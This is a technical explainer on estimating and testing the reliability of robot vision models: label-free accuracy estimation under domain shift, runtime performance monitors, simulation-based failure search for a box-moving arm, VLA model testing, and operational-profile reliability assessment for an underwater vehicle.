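Suppose 20% of the training echoes contained a target. In heavy clutter, the detector outputs 95% "clutter" and 5% "target" for each of 100 new echoes, so it misses the 20 that contain a target. The true error rate is 20%, but the average confidence of 95% implies an error rate of only 5%. To match the training data, the new method has to assign 20 echoes to "target", with a penalty of 0.95 each, and the other 80 to "clutter", with a penalty of 0.05 each. Its estimate is therefore 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 23%.

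The method's weakness is that it assumes targets are as common as before. If only two of the 100 echoes contained a target, the true error rate would be 2%, but the estimate would still be 23%. A person detector moved from a busy warehouse to a quiet one would look much worse than it was. Zang and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for their radar, where clutter changes more than the proportion of targets. They tested the method with and without a threshold on measured echoes from a cargo ship and steel buoys, and report that both versions consistently outperformed other label-free methods. In Li and colleagues' tests on images, a closely related pair of methods had average errors of 7.65 points without a threshold and 6.72 with one.

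### Identical images with different answers

No method can estimate accuracy without labels under every domain shift. For example, two warehouses might each have a curtain of cloudy plastic strips with an orange shape visible behind it. The shape is a safety jacket on a hook in the first warehouse and a worker wearing the same jacket in the second. The two sites could produce exactly the same 1,000 images, with the orange shape in 200 of them. If a network that checks for people answers "no person" for those 200 images and gets 760 of the other 800 right, its accuracy is 96% in the first warehouse and 76% in the second. A label-free method receives the same data from both sites, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

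Suppose a network receives the same images in two warehouses, but its accuracy is 96% in the first and 76% in the second. Any label-free method must give the same estimate for both, because it has the same images, network and training data to work from. An estimate of 86% would be off by ten points at both sites, and any other estimate would be off by more at one of them. A better method or a longer recording can't help, because the inputs would still be the same at both sites.

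Recordings from real sites always differ, but the argument only requires that the differences don't reveal which answer is right. Zang and colleagues make the broader point that unlabelled data and the detector's outputs generally don't determine its true performance unless one restricts how the new data may differ. Every label-free method therefore relies on such a restriction, whether or not its designers state it.

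| Method | What must hold in the new domain | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Confidence equals the probability of being right | The network is confident and wrong in fog |
| ATC | Confidence and errors are related as they were in the validation data | Dim light lowers accuracy but not confidence |
| Zang and colleagues' method | Each class is as common as it was in training | The new site has far fewer people |
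| LanePerf | Features that went with a low score at home still do | A different style of road marking produces familiar features but worse detections |
| Li and colleagues' method | The right answer for a given image is unchanged, and the outside model makes different mistakes | Neither model recognises a person in a protective suit |
| MetaEvaluator | The new network and shift resemble those in its training data | The robot has a new kind of sensor |

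The two warehouses are not an example of covariate shift, because under covariate shift the right answer for any given image stays the same. Zang and colleagues point out that average confidence and ATC both require covariate shift. But it isn't enough for either method, because a network can still make confident mistakes on images unlike any in its training data.

A random labelled sample avoids these assumptions, but the labels have to be right. Someone who sees only the image of the orange shape can't tell the two warehouses apart any better than the network can, so the team would need a second camera behind the curtain or a record of who was standing there.

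### Predicting detection quality on a moving robot

A robot can also estimate its detector's performance while it is moving. Rahman and colleagues built monitors that do this for object detectors. They first run the detector on frames with hand-drawn boxes and calculate its mean average precision for each frame. They then train a second network, the monitor, to predict from the detector's internal features whether that score is below a critical level. The monitor needs no hand-drawn boxes during operation, so it can raise an alarm when it predicts a low score, and the robot can stop relying on the detector. A later version predicts the score over a sliding window of frames.

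The builders have to choose how readily the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose the detector does badly on 2% of frames, and the monitor catches 90% of those but also raises an alarm on 5% of good frames. In 10,000 frames, the monitor would raise 180 justified alarms and 490 false ones. A stricter alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but let more bad frames through. Rahman and colleagues evaluated their monitor in these terms, measuring how much risk the robot avoids by not using doubtful detections.

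Averaging over a window reduces the noise but delays the alarm. A robot that records ten frames a second needs five seconds to fill a window of 50 frames. At 1.5 metres per second, the warehouse vehicle would travel 7.5 metres in that time, but it is supposed to brake when a person is four metres away. Averaging over 50 frames can therefore reveal that the light has become too dim for the detector, but too late to prevent a collision with the first person the detector misses.

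Later work has changed the monitor's inputs more than the principle. LanePerf adds features from a general image network, because the detector's own features may become unreliable under a shift. Wu and colleagues tested it on sets of 50 images and clips of 200, using recordings rather than a moving car. Zang and colleagues prefer to use only the detector's outputs, so the robot needs no second network, and they suggest retraining the detector only when its estimated accuracy drops substantially. In the SESAME project, search-and-rescue drones acted on their estimates in flight.

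A monitor is also subject to the problem of the two warehouses. It learns from labelled frames in conditions its builders already knew about, and a condition that misleads the detector may mislead the monitor too. The builders should therefore test it in conditions they left out of its training and report the share of bad frames it catches in each.

### An interval that can support a decision

In the quality assurance pipeline, a component passes only if the whole interval around its estimated performance lies above the requirement. The interval must therefore account for every important source of error in the estimate. Pham and colleagues define the kind of interval needed, one that contains the true performance with at least a stated probability, such as 95%. The figure of 3.76 ± 0.81 points in their results instead gives the uncertainty in the average error over many tests, and the error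 in any single test can be much larger.

For a labelled sample, the interval has to allow for frames that resemble each other. If the team labels m frames from each encounter and the correlation between their results is r, then n frames are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. Take 200 frames from 20 encounters, with ten frames each and a correlation of 0.5. They are worth about 36 independent frames, so the margin at 90% accuracy is nearly 10 points instead of 4.2. Spreading the same 200 labels over 200 encounters would restore the smaller margin. Labelling mistakes also count. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the measured accuracy could be up to two points too high or too low, and labelling more images with the same error rate wouldn't change that.

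A label-free accuracy estimate needs a different kind of error interval, because its main error comes from the domain. If fog makes the detector overconfident, a million foggy images will give a very stable estimate that is still too high. An interval based on the number of images would be narrow and misleading. The team has to measure the estimator's error on whole domains that were not used to calibrate it.

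Suppose the team has labelled data from 19 earlier sites, and the estimator overestimated recall by at most six points at those sites. If the new site is like a random draw from the same population, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the overestimate there will be larger. Subtracting six points from the estimate therefore gives a lower limit that holds with 95% probability. If the detector must have a recall of at least 95%, even an estimate of 100% would fail, because its lower limit is 94%. The label-free estimate therefore could not show that the detector meets the requirement, however good the detector was. It could still give the team a reason to stop the robot and investigate.

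Few teams have 19 labelled sites. LanePerf's evaluation covered ten new conditions, and the same reasoning applied to ten supports a probability of only 10/11, or about 91%. The reasoning also requires the new site to resemble the earlier ones as a group. If all 19 were indoor warehouses, their errors can't justify an interval for a foggy yard.

The interval should also match the decision. If a robot will work in both bright and dim aisles, the team needs an interval for each condition, and each extra comparison adds another chance of passing a bad component. If a detector falls just short of the requirement in five conditions, and five independent checks each have a 5% chance of wrongly passing it, the chance of at least one wrong pass is about 23%. A few hundred images are far too few to verify much stricter requirements, such as one miss in a million encounters.

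Label-free scores can still make the estimate from a random sample more precise. Suppose an estimator scores how likely the network is to be right on each of 20,000 images from the new site, and the average score is 94%. The team labels 200 random images, and the network gets 89% of them right. The average score for those 200 is 93%, which suggests that the sample is slightly harder than the site as a whole. The team can therefore raise its estimate from 89% by up to one point, depending on how closely scores and correct answers agree in the sample.

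The scores here are about four points too high, but this doesn't bias the adjustment, which uses only the difference in scores between the sample and the site. Statisticians call this method a regression estimator. If the correlation between scores and correct answers is 0.6, the margin falls from 4.2 points to about 3.3, the same as labelling 312 images without the adjustment. If the scores don't predict correct answers at the new site, the adjustment shrinks towards zero and the margin stays close to 4.2 points.

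## A robot arm's vision model tested in simulation

Even a precise estimate of a network's accuracy in a new domain doesn't show whether a robot will complete its task, because that also depends on the robot's arm, its gripper and the software that moves them. A simulator can run all of these together with the network, and it can label its own images because it has the position of every object it draws. *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (Humeniuk, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulator in this way, with a method called MARTENS, to test an arm that moves cardboard boxes from a conveyor belt to a pallet.

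### Searching for scenes that make the arm fail

The tests covered two versions of the arm. One lifts 17 by 14 cm boxes with a suction gripper, and the other grips 12 by 8 cm boxes between two fingers. In both, a fixed camera above the belt photographs three boxes, and YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, outputs the centre and rotation of each. The controller sends the arm to the box with the highest confidence score. The arm picks up the box, turns it to line up with the pallet and puts it down, then repeats the cycle.

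The simulator, NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, simulates the physics and renders photorealistic camera images. Humeniuk and colleagues trained a separate detector for each version on 960 simulated images, and both reached a mAP of 0.98 on another 240. They then ran the whole system and checked whether each box ended up within 5 degrees of the pallet's direction and no further from its target than half the box's size.

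A scene consists of ten numbers: two coordinates and a rotation for each of the three boxes, and the brightness of the light. To find scenes that cause failures, the researchers used a genetic algorithm. It starts with 40 random scenes, runs the arm in each one and gives each a score. Then it combines high-scoring scenes by swapping parts of their lists, changes some of the numbers at random and repeats the process. The score is in effect

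0.5 × (largest position error in cm) + 0.5 × (largest rotation error in degrees)

where the errors are the differences between the detector's output and the true values. Errors of 2 cm and 4 degrees give a score of 3. A plain pass or fail would work less well, because it gives no basis for choosing between two scenes that both pass. Each scene took about five minutes to simulate, so a search covered only 220 scenes. Humeniuk and colleagues ran it five times for each arm and generated as many scenes at random for comparison.

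### Soft and hard failures

Humeniuk and colleagues call a failure soft if a poor prediction led the robot to violate a requirement, and hard if the prediction was acceptable and the robot still failed. They also count near-fails, in which the robot completed the task even though the detector misjudged a box's centre by more than 1 cm or its rotation by more than 5 degrees.

| Gripper | Scenes | Number run | Soft failures | Hard failures | Near-fails |
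|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction | Random | 1,093 | 510 | 22 | 26 |
| Suction | Genetic algorithm | 1,082 | 782 | 12 | 45 |
| Two fingers | Random | 1,100 | 9 | 18 | 33 |
| Two fingers | Genetic algorithm | 1,084 | 12 | 22 | 112 |

In the random scenes, the suction arm failed 49% of the time and the two-fingered arm 2.5%, although both detectors had the same mAP. Some failures may have occurred because boxes were rotated by up to 25 degrees either way in the training images but by up to 30 in the test scenes. About 42% of random scenes would include at least one box outside the training range (1 − (25/30)³). This applies to both arms, so it can't explain the difference between them.

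The detector's accuracy did not always predict whether the arm completed its task. In one scene, the detector located the boxes correctly, but they lay too close together for the two-fingered gripper to get around the one it had to pick. In 145 other scenes, the detector's error exceeded the limits, but the arm still placed the boxes properly.

The effect of a poor prediction depended heavily on the gripper. With poor predictions, the two-fingered arm still succeeded in 145 of 166 scenes (87%), but the suction arm succeeded in only 71 of 1,363 (5%). This contrast is surprising because two-fingered grippers usually need more precise positioning, and Humeniuk and colleagues don't explain it. A plausible reason is that the fingers straighten the box as they close on it. If a box lies at 20 degrees and the detector reports 13, a suction gripper places the box on the pallet with the 7-degree error,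 which exceeds the 5-degree limit, while two flat fingers press the box into line. A detector's accuracy requirement therefore has to be based on the robot that will use it, and a safety case has to justify how the requirement follows from that robot.

### What the genetic algorithm added

For the suction arm, the genetic algorithm found 794 failures and random generation found 532. For the two-fingered arm, the counts were 34 and 27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The algorithm found far more near-fails with that arm, as expected, because its score rewards poor predictions. The same score makes the algorithm poorly suited to finding hard failures, and with the suction arm it found fewer of them than random generation did. A team looking for faults in the gripper or the controller could instead score the distance between each placed box and its target.

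Humeniuk and colleagues measured how varied the failing scenes were by averaging the distance from each scene to the failing scene least like it. With the suction arm, this average was 0.488 for the genetic algorithm and 0.406 for random generation. With the two-fingered arm, it was 0.235 for the genetic algorithm and 0.188 for random generation. Both differences were statistically significant. However, the average tends to be higher for larger collections, because the most distant failing scene tends to be further away when there are more scenes. The variety of failure modes, such as a misjudged rotation combined with a misplaced box, did not differ significantly between the two methods.

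### Retraining on the failures

The researchers retrained each detector on simulator-labeled images from the failures and near-fails, then reran the same scenes. The suction arm now passed 1,395 of 1,397 scenes, and the two-fingered arm passed 204 of 206. Humeniuk and colleagues report that this repaired more than 99% of the failures. But 145 of the two-fingered arm's 206 scenes were near-fails, in which the arm had already completed the task. Retraining fixed at least 59 of its 61 real failures, or 97%.

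More importantly, Humeniuk and colleagues had just retrained the network on these scenes, so the result shows that it learned them. A new search against the retrained network would have shown whether failures remained elsewhere, but they don't report one.

Retraining also reduced the hard failures from 74 to 4, although only the vision model had changed. The researchers conclude that a more precise detector can compensate for flaws in the control design. If so, many "acceptable" predictions contained small errors that contributed to the failures, and the line between soft and hard failures depends on the chosen tolerance. Some of the 74 tests might also have passed a second time with the old network, since the simulator does not behave identically on every run. Rerunning them with that network would show how many do.

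No vision model could have prevented the four remaining failures. Sometimes the arm shook just before releasing a box, because it had reached a position where the controller's calculation of the joint movements failed. In other scenes, the boxes were too close together for the fingers to fit between them. Engineers at Sycodal, the company that took part in the study, suggested a short pause before release and a faster conveyor to space out the boxes. These findings are arguably the most useful in the study, because testing the detector alone would not have revealed them.

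### From simulated images to real ones

One objection to testing in simulation is that simulated images and physics differ from real ones. Humeniuk and colleagues photographed about 100 real scenes for each arm to test the simulated images. The table shows the detectors' mAP.

| Training | Real test images | Suction arm | Two-fingered arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated images | All, about 100 | 0.911 | 0.723 |
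| Simulated images and failing scenes | All, about 100 | 0.915 | 0.822 |
| Real images only | About 20 | 0.806 | 0.755 |
| Simulated, then real images | About 20 | 0.936 | 0.871 |
| Simulated images and failing scenes, then real images | About 20 | 0.948 | 0.892 |

On real images, the original detector for the two-fingered arm scored 26 points lower than on simulated ones, and the suction arm's scored 7 points lower. Retraining on failures recovered ten points for the two-fingered arm and almost none for the suction arm. The engineers attributed the two-fingered arm's lower scores to lens distortion in the real camera, which the simulation lacked. Starting training with simulated images also worked much better than training on about 60 real images alone. With only 20 test images, the results in the last two rows are too close to tell apart.

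Humeniuk and colleagues left testing the detectors on a physical arm to future work. The mAP on real images cannot replace this test, since in simulation failures occurred in half of the random scenes despite a mAP of 0.98. The simulation also assumed perfect camera calibration. On a real arm, a calibration error of 1 cm would use up the whole position tolerance even if the detector made no error.

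### Whether simulated failures recur on hardware

Le Goues and colleagues call the difference between the real and simulated worlds the simulation reality gap, and write that field testing is still the gold standard for robotics. The most direct way to measure the gap is to run the same control program in both worlds. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) did this by running five policies on the SO-101, a cheap 3D-printed arm, and on a simulated copy of it. Each policy is a program that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements.

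The simulation overestimated every policy's success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Success rates can also hide differences in particular scenes, so Hickok compared matched episodes. Simulated and real outcomes agreed in 56% to 91% of them, depending on the policy. Across all policies, 57 episodes succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the real arm. Simulated successes were thus less trustworthy than simulated failures, which seldom became successes on the real arm.

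Even so, the simulation ranked the five policies exactly as the real arm did. Researchers measure this with a rank correlation and with the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which accounts for how serious ranking errors are. Suppose three policies succeed 60%, 50% and 20% of the time on a real arm, and 80%, 85% and 40% in simulation. The simulation swaps the first two, whose real success rates differ by 10 points, so each contributes 0.10. The third is ranked correctly and contributes 0, so the MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3, or 0.067. Hickok's value was 0, but with only five policies its 95% interval extended to 0.169. Such a simulation can help a team choose between two policies but can't support a claim that either one succeeds 95% of the time.

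The direction of the error may depend on where the policy learned its task. The policies in Hickok's comparison had seen no real data from that setup, and did better in simulation. *X2Real* (2026) describes a policy trained on real demonstrations and then tested in a simulated copy of the scene. The policy put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, and it succeeded in different ways in simulation and in reality. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.84. If this pattern is general, the success rates in MARTENS are probably too high, because its detectors learned from simulated images.

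The conditions that cause failures seem to carry over from simulation to real robots better than the failure rates do. Hickok trained one policy only on real data and another only on simulated data, and their success rates across 15 combinations of task and object group had a correlation of 0.86. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which maps where pick-and-place fails in Isaac Sim, cites earlier work in which the parameters responsible for failures transferred well even when exact thresholds differed. It adds that its own failure boundaries still need real-world validation. Some failures are caused by differences between simulation and reality. In *CoEnv* (2026), a stacked cube slipped off on the real robot because its position differed slightly from the simulated one.

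Simulated failures are therefore useful for deciding what to test on the real arm. If the two-fingered gripper fails in simulation when boxes are less than 3 cm apart, the team can set out real boxes at gaps from 1 to 6 cm and find the true limit in an afternoon.

### When one model maps images to movements

MARTENS can separate soft failures from hard ones because its detector passes the controller a position that testers can compare with the truth. A vision-language-action (VLA) model has no such step. It takes a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the Pepsi can", and outputs numbers that move the arm, rotate the gripper and open or close it. Then it takes a new image and repeats the process. If the gripper closes beside the can, testers can't tell from the output whether the model located the can incorrectly or located it correctly but chose the wrong movement.

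*VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) scores a robot's task in stages. It generates simulated scenes by varying the objects, their positions, the light and the camera, then checks whether the robot grasped the right object, moved it and finished the task. Across seven models and 1,000 scenes, the average success rate was 13% for picking up an object, 6% for moving one object near another, and about 1% for placing one on or in another. The robot grasped the right object in only 23% of pick-up scenes, so most attempts failed at the first stage.

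Controlled changes gave some indication of the cause. One model picked up a Pepsi can when it stood alone, but picked up a 7 Up can instead when two other cans were nearby, which suggests a recognition error. The researchers also reran 1,434 successful scenes with altered conditions. In brighter or dimmer light, 61% still succeeded, but only 34% did after the camera was moved by up to 5 cm and rotated by up to 5 degrees about each axis. The success rate for picking up objects fell from 12.8% to 3.3% with unfamiliar objects and to 8.6% with reworded instructions. These models date from 2022 to 2024. Newer ones do better, and the best learned policies in Hickok's benchmark succeed about 61% of the time, although on different tasks.

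Wang and colleagues judged that neuron coverage would take too much computation for such large models, so they instead measured the share of table positions at which a target object had appeared. That share was about 10% for 10 scenes, 64% for 100 and 100% for 1,000. Random placement on a table divided into 100 equal squares would give almost the same figures (for 100 scenes, 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ is 63%). The score therefore reflects little more than the number of scenes, and it ignores light, camera and wording.

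### Quality and uncertainty of movements

A check of the final state also passes clumsy runs. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) had engineers grade 908 successful runs by three VLA models. The engineers rated 404 as high quality, 197 as medium and 307 as low. The low-quality runs typically involved repeated drops, collisions or long hesitation. π0 and SpatialVLA had similar numbers of successes at picking up objects, 161 and 191, but only 51 of π0's were high quality, compared with 132 of SpatialVLA's. The automatic check had also passed 79 other runs that should not have counted, for example because the object was already in place at the start. The scenes came from VLATest, so some of the 1% success rates for placing objects may be spurious too.

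Valle and colleagues then tried to predict these grades with eight measures of uncertainty and five of quality. Their most consistent quality measure is the change in the gripper's velocity from one step to the next:

| pₜ − 2pₜ₋₁ + pₜ₋₂ |

where pₜ is the gripper's position at step t. Positions of 0, 2 and 4 cm give 0, because the speed is steady. Positions of 0, 2 and 1 cm give 3, because the gripper reversed. For picking up objects, the rank correlation between this measure and poor grades was between 0.56 and 0.70 for the three models. For moving one object near another, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.42.

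The models' own confidence was less dependable. For π0, the correlation between low confidence and poor grades was 0.60 when picking up objects but −0.66 when stacking them, so in stacking the model tended to be more confident in its worse runs. An alarm threshold set on one task could therefore flag the better runs on another. Smoothness can also mislead, because a robot that never finds the object and stays still would be rated perfectly smooth. The measure that best separated successes from failures tracks the gripper's progress towards its goal, but it needs the goal's true position, which is usually available only in simulation, and it nearly restates the definition of success.

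Another approach compares two runs, using metamorphic relations like the one DeepTest applied to steering angles. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) started from 1,864 successful runs and changed each in five ways. Using a synonym in the instruction, changing the light slightly or adding an object out of the way should leave the gripper's path nearly unchanged, while moving the target or adding "don't" to the instruction should alter it. The table shows how many of the 9,320 changed runs failed the ordinary success check, violated the relation or did both, for three limits on the distance between the paths.

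| Distance limit | Failed success check only | Violated relation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 |
| 0.2 m | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 |
| 0.3 m | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 |

Valle and colleagues set these limits at roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the observed distances, so about 80%, 50% and 20% of pairs would exceed them however good the models were. The actual figures were 77%, 48% and 25%. The totals are therefore poor evidence of how many faults the models have. A violation also need not be a fault, since a robot can pick up an apple equally well along two different paths. The relations are more useful for selecting runs to inspect. When two experts reviewed a sample of 192 failures, the violations included collisions, oscillating movements and needless detours that the success check had passed.

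All three studies used SimplerEnv, a simulation built to predict how real robots will perform. Hickok cites a later comparison in which SimplerEnv's ranking of five policies agreed only weakly with their ranking in 1,115 real runs. A model that handles a shifted camera better than other models in SimplerEnv may therefore not do so on a real robot. Finding out requires moving a real camera by 5 cm and running the tasks again.

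## The reliability of an underwater robot's vision

Searching for failures in simulation shows where a robot arm goes wrong, but not how often it will go wrong at work, because the search favours difficult scenes. A reliability assessment estimates that frequency. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) develops one for image classifiers and tries it on an autonomous underwater vehicle, a robot that inspects equipment such as pipelines and wind-farm cables without a pilot. The assessment estimates the probability that the classifier will misclassify the next input it receives.

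### The vehicle and its task

The vehicle is a BlueROV2, a small craft with eight thrusters, a stereo camera and a sonar. On a mission, it follows waypoints, looks for objects along the way, inspects those of interest and then steers into a docking cage. YOLOv3, an older detector from the same family as the one on the robot arm, recognises six objects: the docking cage, a pipe, an oil barrel, a floating ball, a gas tank and a smaller gas canister. The path planner uses the detector's output, so a wrong label can send the vehicle too close to an object it should avoid.

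Dong and colleagues ran these missions only in simulation, in a copy of a laboratory wave tank. They trained the detector on images from a larger simulated pool so that it would not memorise the tank. Demonstrations on two real underwater vehicles had been announced on the University of Liverpool's page for *SOLITUDE*, the project behind the study, but the physical robot in the published study is a ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs.

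### From hazards to a reliability target

Dong and colleagues start from the mission's goals to work out how reliable the detector has to be. The vehicle should miss no asset it has to inspect, hit nothing, keep a safe distance from assets and dock safely. They then carry out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry in which experts consider standard ways each flow of data or control could deviate, such as "too late", "no value" or "wrong value".

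If the detector misclassifies an object, it passes a wrong value to the path planner, which can lead to erratic navigation, a collision or a failed inspection. Proposed remedies include acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, and keeping a larger distance whenever the vehicle is uncertain. The extra distance helps only if the network's confidence drops when it is wrong, which often doesn't happen on unfamiliar data.

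A fault tree then connects the failures of single components to a hazard through AND and OR gates. Dong and colleagues draw one for the loss of a safe distance but derive no numerical requirement from it, so the following figures are only an illustration. Suppose the vehicle may come too close to an asset in at most 1 of 10,000 approaches. This happens if the thrusters fail, with a probability of 0.00005, or if the detector misclassifies the asset and the sonar also gives no warning, which is the case 5% of the time. If p is the probability of misclassification, the requirement is

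0.00005 + 0.05 × p ≤ 0.0001

so p can be at most 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. The multiplication assumes that the two sensors fail independently. If the sonar missed half of the assets that the detector misclassified, perhaps because both have trouble with thin cables, p would have to be ten times smaller.

Someone still has to choose the 1 in 10,000 at the top of the tree, and Dong and colleagues list several legal principles for doing so. UK law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For the underwater vehicle, they suggest matching the average performance of human divers or of people who steer such craft remotely, but they expect a lack of data on that performance to make this difficult. Estimating a human collision rate of about 1 in 10,000 would take records of some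 100,000 approaches, which would contain only about ten collisions. The hazard analysis therefore identifies which misclassifications matter, but it doesn't set an acceptable rate for them.

### What error-free tests can show

An error probability is well defined only for a given operational profile, the probabilities with which different inputs occur in actual use. The vehicle's profile covers how often it encounters each object, from what distance and angle, and in what light and water. Dong and colleagues define the probability of misclassification per random input as the chance that the network mislabels an input drawn at random from this profile.

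The simplest way to limit that probability is to draw n independent inputs from the profile and check the network's answer to each. If the true probability is p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 3,000 error-free inputs, the bound is 0.000998, or about 1 in 1,000, which would just meet the requirement in the fault tree above. A single error among the 3,000 would weaken the bound to about 1 in 630. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 error-free inputs.

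This argument assumes nothing about how the network works, but it needs a correct label for every input, and the inputs must come from the profile. The first version of the study, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), points out that ordinary accuracy testing makes the same assumption about its test set and also needs many samples to support a claim of high reliability.

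Video frames of the same scene are not independent inputs. YOLOv3 can process up to 100 frames a second, so the vehicle could record 3,000 error-free frames by hovering in front of one pipe for 30 seconds, but those frames would provide little more evidence than one independent input. Dong and colleagues therefore count only the frame in which an object first appears, for instance when it first covers more than a certain number of pixels.

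With six objects per mission, 3,000 first appearances take 500 missions. Appearances within a mission still share the same light and water, so their errors may be correlated. If the correlation is 0.2, the formula given earlier for repeated frames makes 3,000 appearances equivalent to 1,500 independent ones, and the bound weakens to roughly 1 in 500. The 500 missions also sample only the same six objects in the same tank, so an operator can infer little from them about work at sea.

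Moving the vehicle to a new site voids the bound because it changes the profile. Suppose 1% of the 3,000 error-free inputs showed murky water. Those 30 inputs alone support a bound no tighter than 9.5% on the error rate in murky water. If the vehicle moves to a harbour where 30% of the inputs are murky, its overall error rate could be nearly 3%, almost 30 times the original bound. In general, if no input becomes more than c times as likely, the bound grows by at most a factor of c. If the test included no murky water, no such c exists and the test gives no bound for the harbour.

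### Dividing the inputs into cells

Thousands of independent, labelled, error-free inputs are hard to obtain, so Dong and colleagues try to learn more from each labelled input. They test the network on many slight variations of it and weight the results by how often such inputs occur. They demonstrate the method on points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes.

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same right answer. To choose the size, the researchers measure how close points of different classes come to each other. In the demonstration this gave cells 0.004 wide in a square with sides of 1, or 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
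2. Estimate how often an input falls in each cell. The program places a smooth bump on every recorded point and averages the bumps, the same technique that likelihood-based surprise adequacy uses. The height at a cell's centre multiplied by the cell's area is the estimated probability. This step needs no labels, and repeating it on random resamples of the data shows how uncertain the estimate is.
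3. Estimate the chance of error in each cell by drawing random points from it and counting the network's mistakes. Where a cell contains labelled data, their label is the right answer. Where it contains none, the program takes a majority vote of the network's own answers. Where it contains data with different labels, the program sets the chance of error to 100%.
4. Combine the cells into one probability and calculate its uncertainty.

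The formula for the last step is

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

where λ is the probability of misclassification per random input, Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the chance of error within that cell. If all the estimates are independent, the variance of λ is

V(λ) = Σ [ λᵢ² × V(Opᵢ) + Opᵢ² × V(λᵢ) + V(Opᵢ) × V(λᵢ) ]

and the upper limit at 97.5% confidence is λ + 1.96 × √V(λ).

Suppose there were only three cells. (Real cells are far smaller than these.) The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

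| Cell | Share of inputs | Chance of error | Contribution to λ | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe, clear water | 0.70 ± 0.02 | 0.001 ± 0.0005 | 0.0007 | 0.12 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Oil barrel, far away | 0.25 ± 0.02 | 0.010 ± 0.003 | 0.0025 | 0.61 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Docking cage, murky water | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.100 ± 0.020 | 0.0050 | 2.04 × 10⁻⁶ |

For the docking cage, the variance is 0.1² × 0.01² + 0.05² × 0.02² + 0.01² × 0.02², or 2.04 × 10⁻⁶. The variances add up to 2.77 × 10⁻⁶, whose square root is 0.0017. The total probability of misclassification is 0.0082, so its upper limit is 0.0082 + 1.96 × 0.0017, or about 1.15%.

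The docking cage in murky water accounts for 5% of the inputs but 61% of the expected errors and 74% of the variance, so the team should test there next. The simple error-free bound doesn't show where to test. As with the bright and dim aisles, the team can reweight the cells for a new site if the tests covered its conditions. If the cells' shares at that site were 50%, 20% and 30%, the estimate would rise to 3.25%.

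### From points to images

This procedure doesn't work directly on images, because dividing up the space of possible images produces too many cells. Each of the vehicle's images has 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 196,608 numbers. Even splitting the range of each number in two would give 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells, a number with more than 59,000 digits.

Dong and colleagues therefore test only a random sample of cells, each centred on an image derived from their data. A variational autoencoder, which input distribution coverage also uses, compresses each of the vehicle's images to eight numbers, and the program estimates the operational profile in terms of those numbers. The program then rebuilds an image from the eight numbers, adds small random changes to the pixels and measures how often the network under test makes a mistake. The final estimate is an average over the sampled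 cells, each weighted by its estimated frequency.

Small random changes seldom cause an error, so plain sampling might never find one. The researchers use multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, each of which needs only a modest number of samples. If one variation in ten brings the network part of the way towards an error, one in ten of those brings it further, and one in ten of those causes the error, the probability of an error is 0.1³, or 0.001. For one handwritten digit, the estimated probability was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. That figure covers only uniform random noise on a single image, and the chance that someone labelled the digit wrongly is certainly much higher.

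The rebuilt images are a weakness for underwater use. According to Dong and colleagues, the images preserve the essential features of the objects and blur the less important background. But the background shows how murky the water is, and murky water is one of the conditions most likely to cause detection errors.

The weighting seems to have a more serious flaw, because it counts the frequency of common images twice, first through their number in the sample and again through their weights. Suppose 90 of 100 recorded images show a common scene that the network never gets wrong, and ten show a rare scene with an error rate of 10%. If the recording represents the operational profile, as the model assumes, the plain average of 1% is the right estimate. If the program weights each common image nine times as heavily as each rare one, the estimate becomes (10 × 1 × 10%) / (90 × 9 + 10 × 1), or about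 0.12%. Such weights would be appropriate if the program drew cells evenly from the whole input space, but it draws them from the recorded images.

### Results on benchmarks

The table compares the model's estimates with the networks' ordinary test errors. Adversarial training means training the network on images altered to mislead it, which usually makes it less sensitive to small changes.

| Data | Training | Test error | Estimated probability of misclassification |
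|---|---|---|---|
| Points, demonstration | Normal | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse | Normal | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense | Normal | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Normal | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Normal | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

The two columns should be close, because the test error is an unbiased estimate of the probability of misclassification if the test images come from the operational profile. With 10,000 test digits, the test error of 2.35% is accurate to within about 0.3 percentage points, yet the model's estimate is 50 times lower. For the photographs, the model's estimate is nearly four times higher than the test error.

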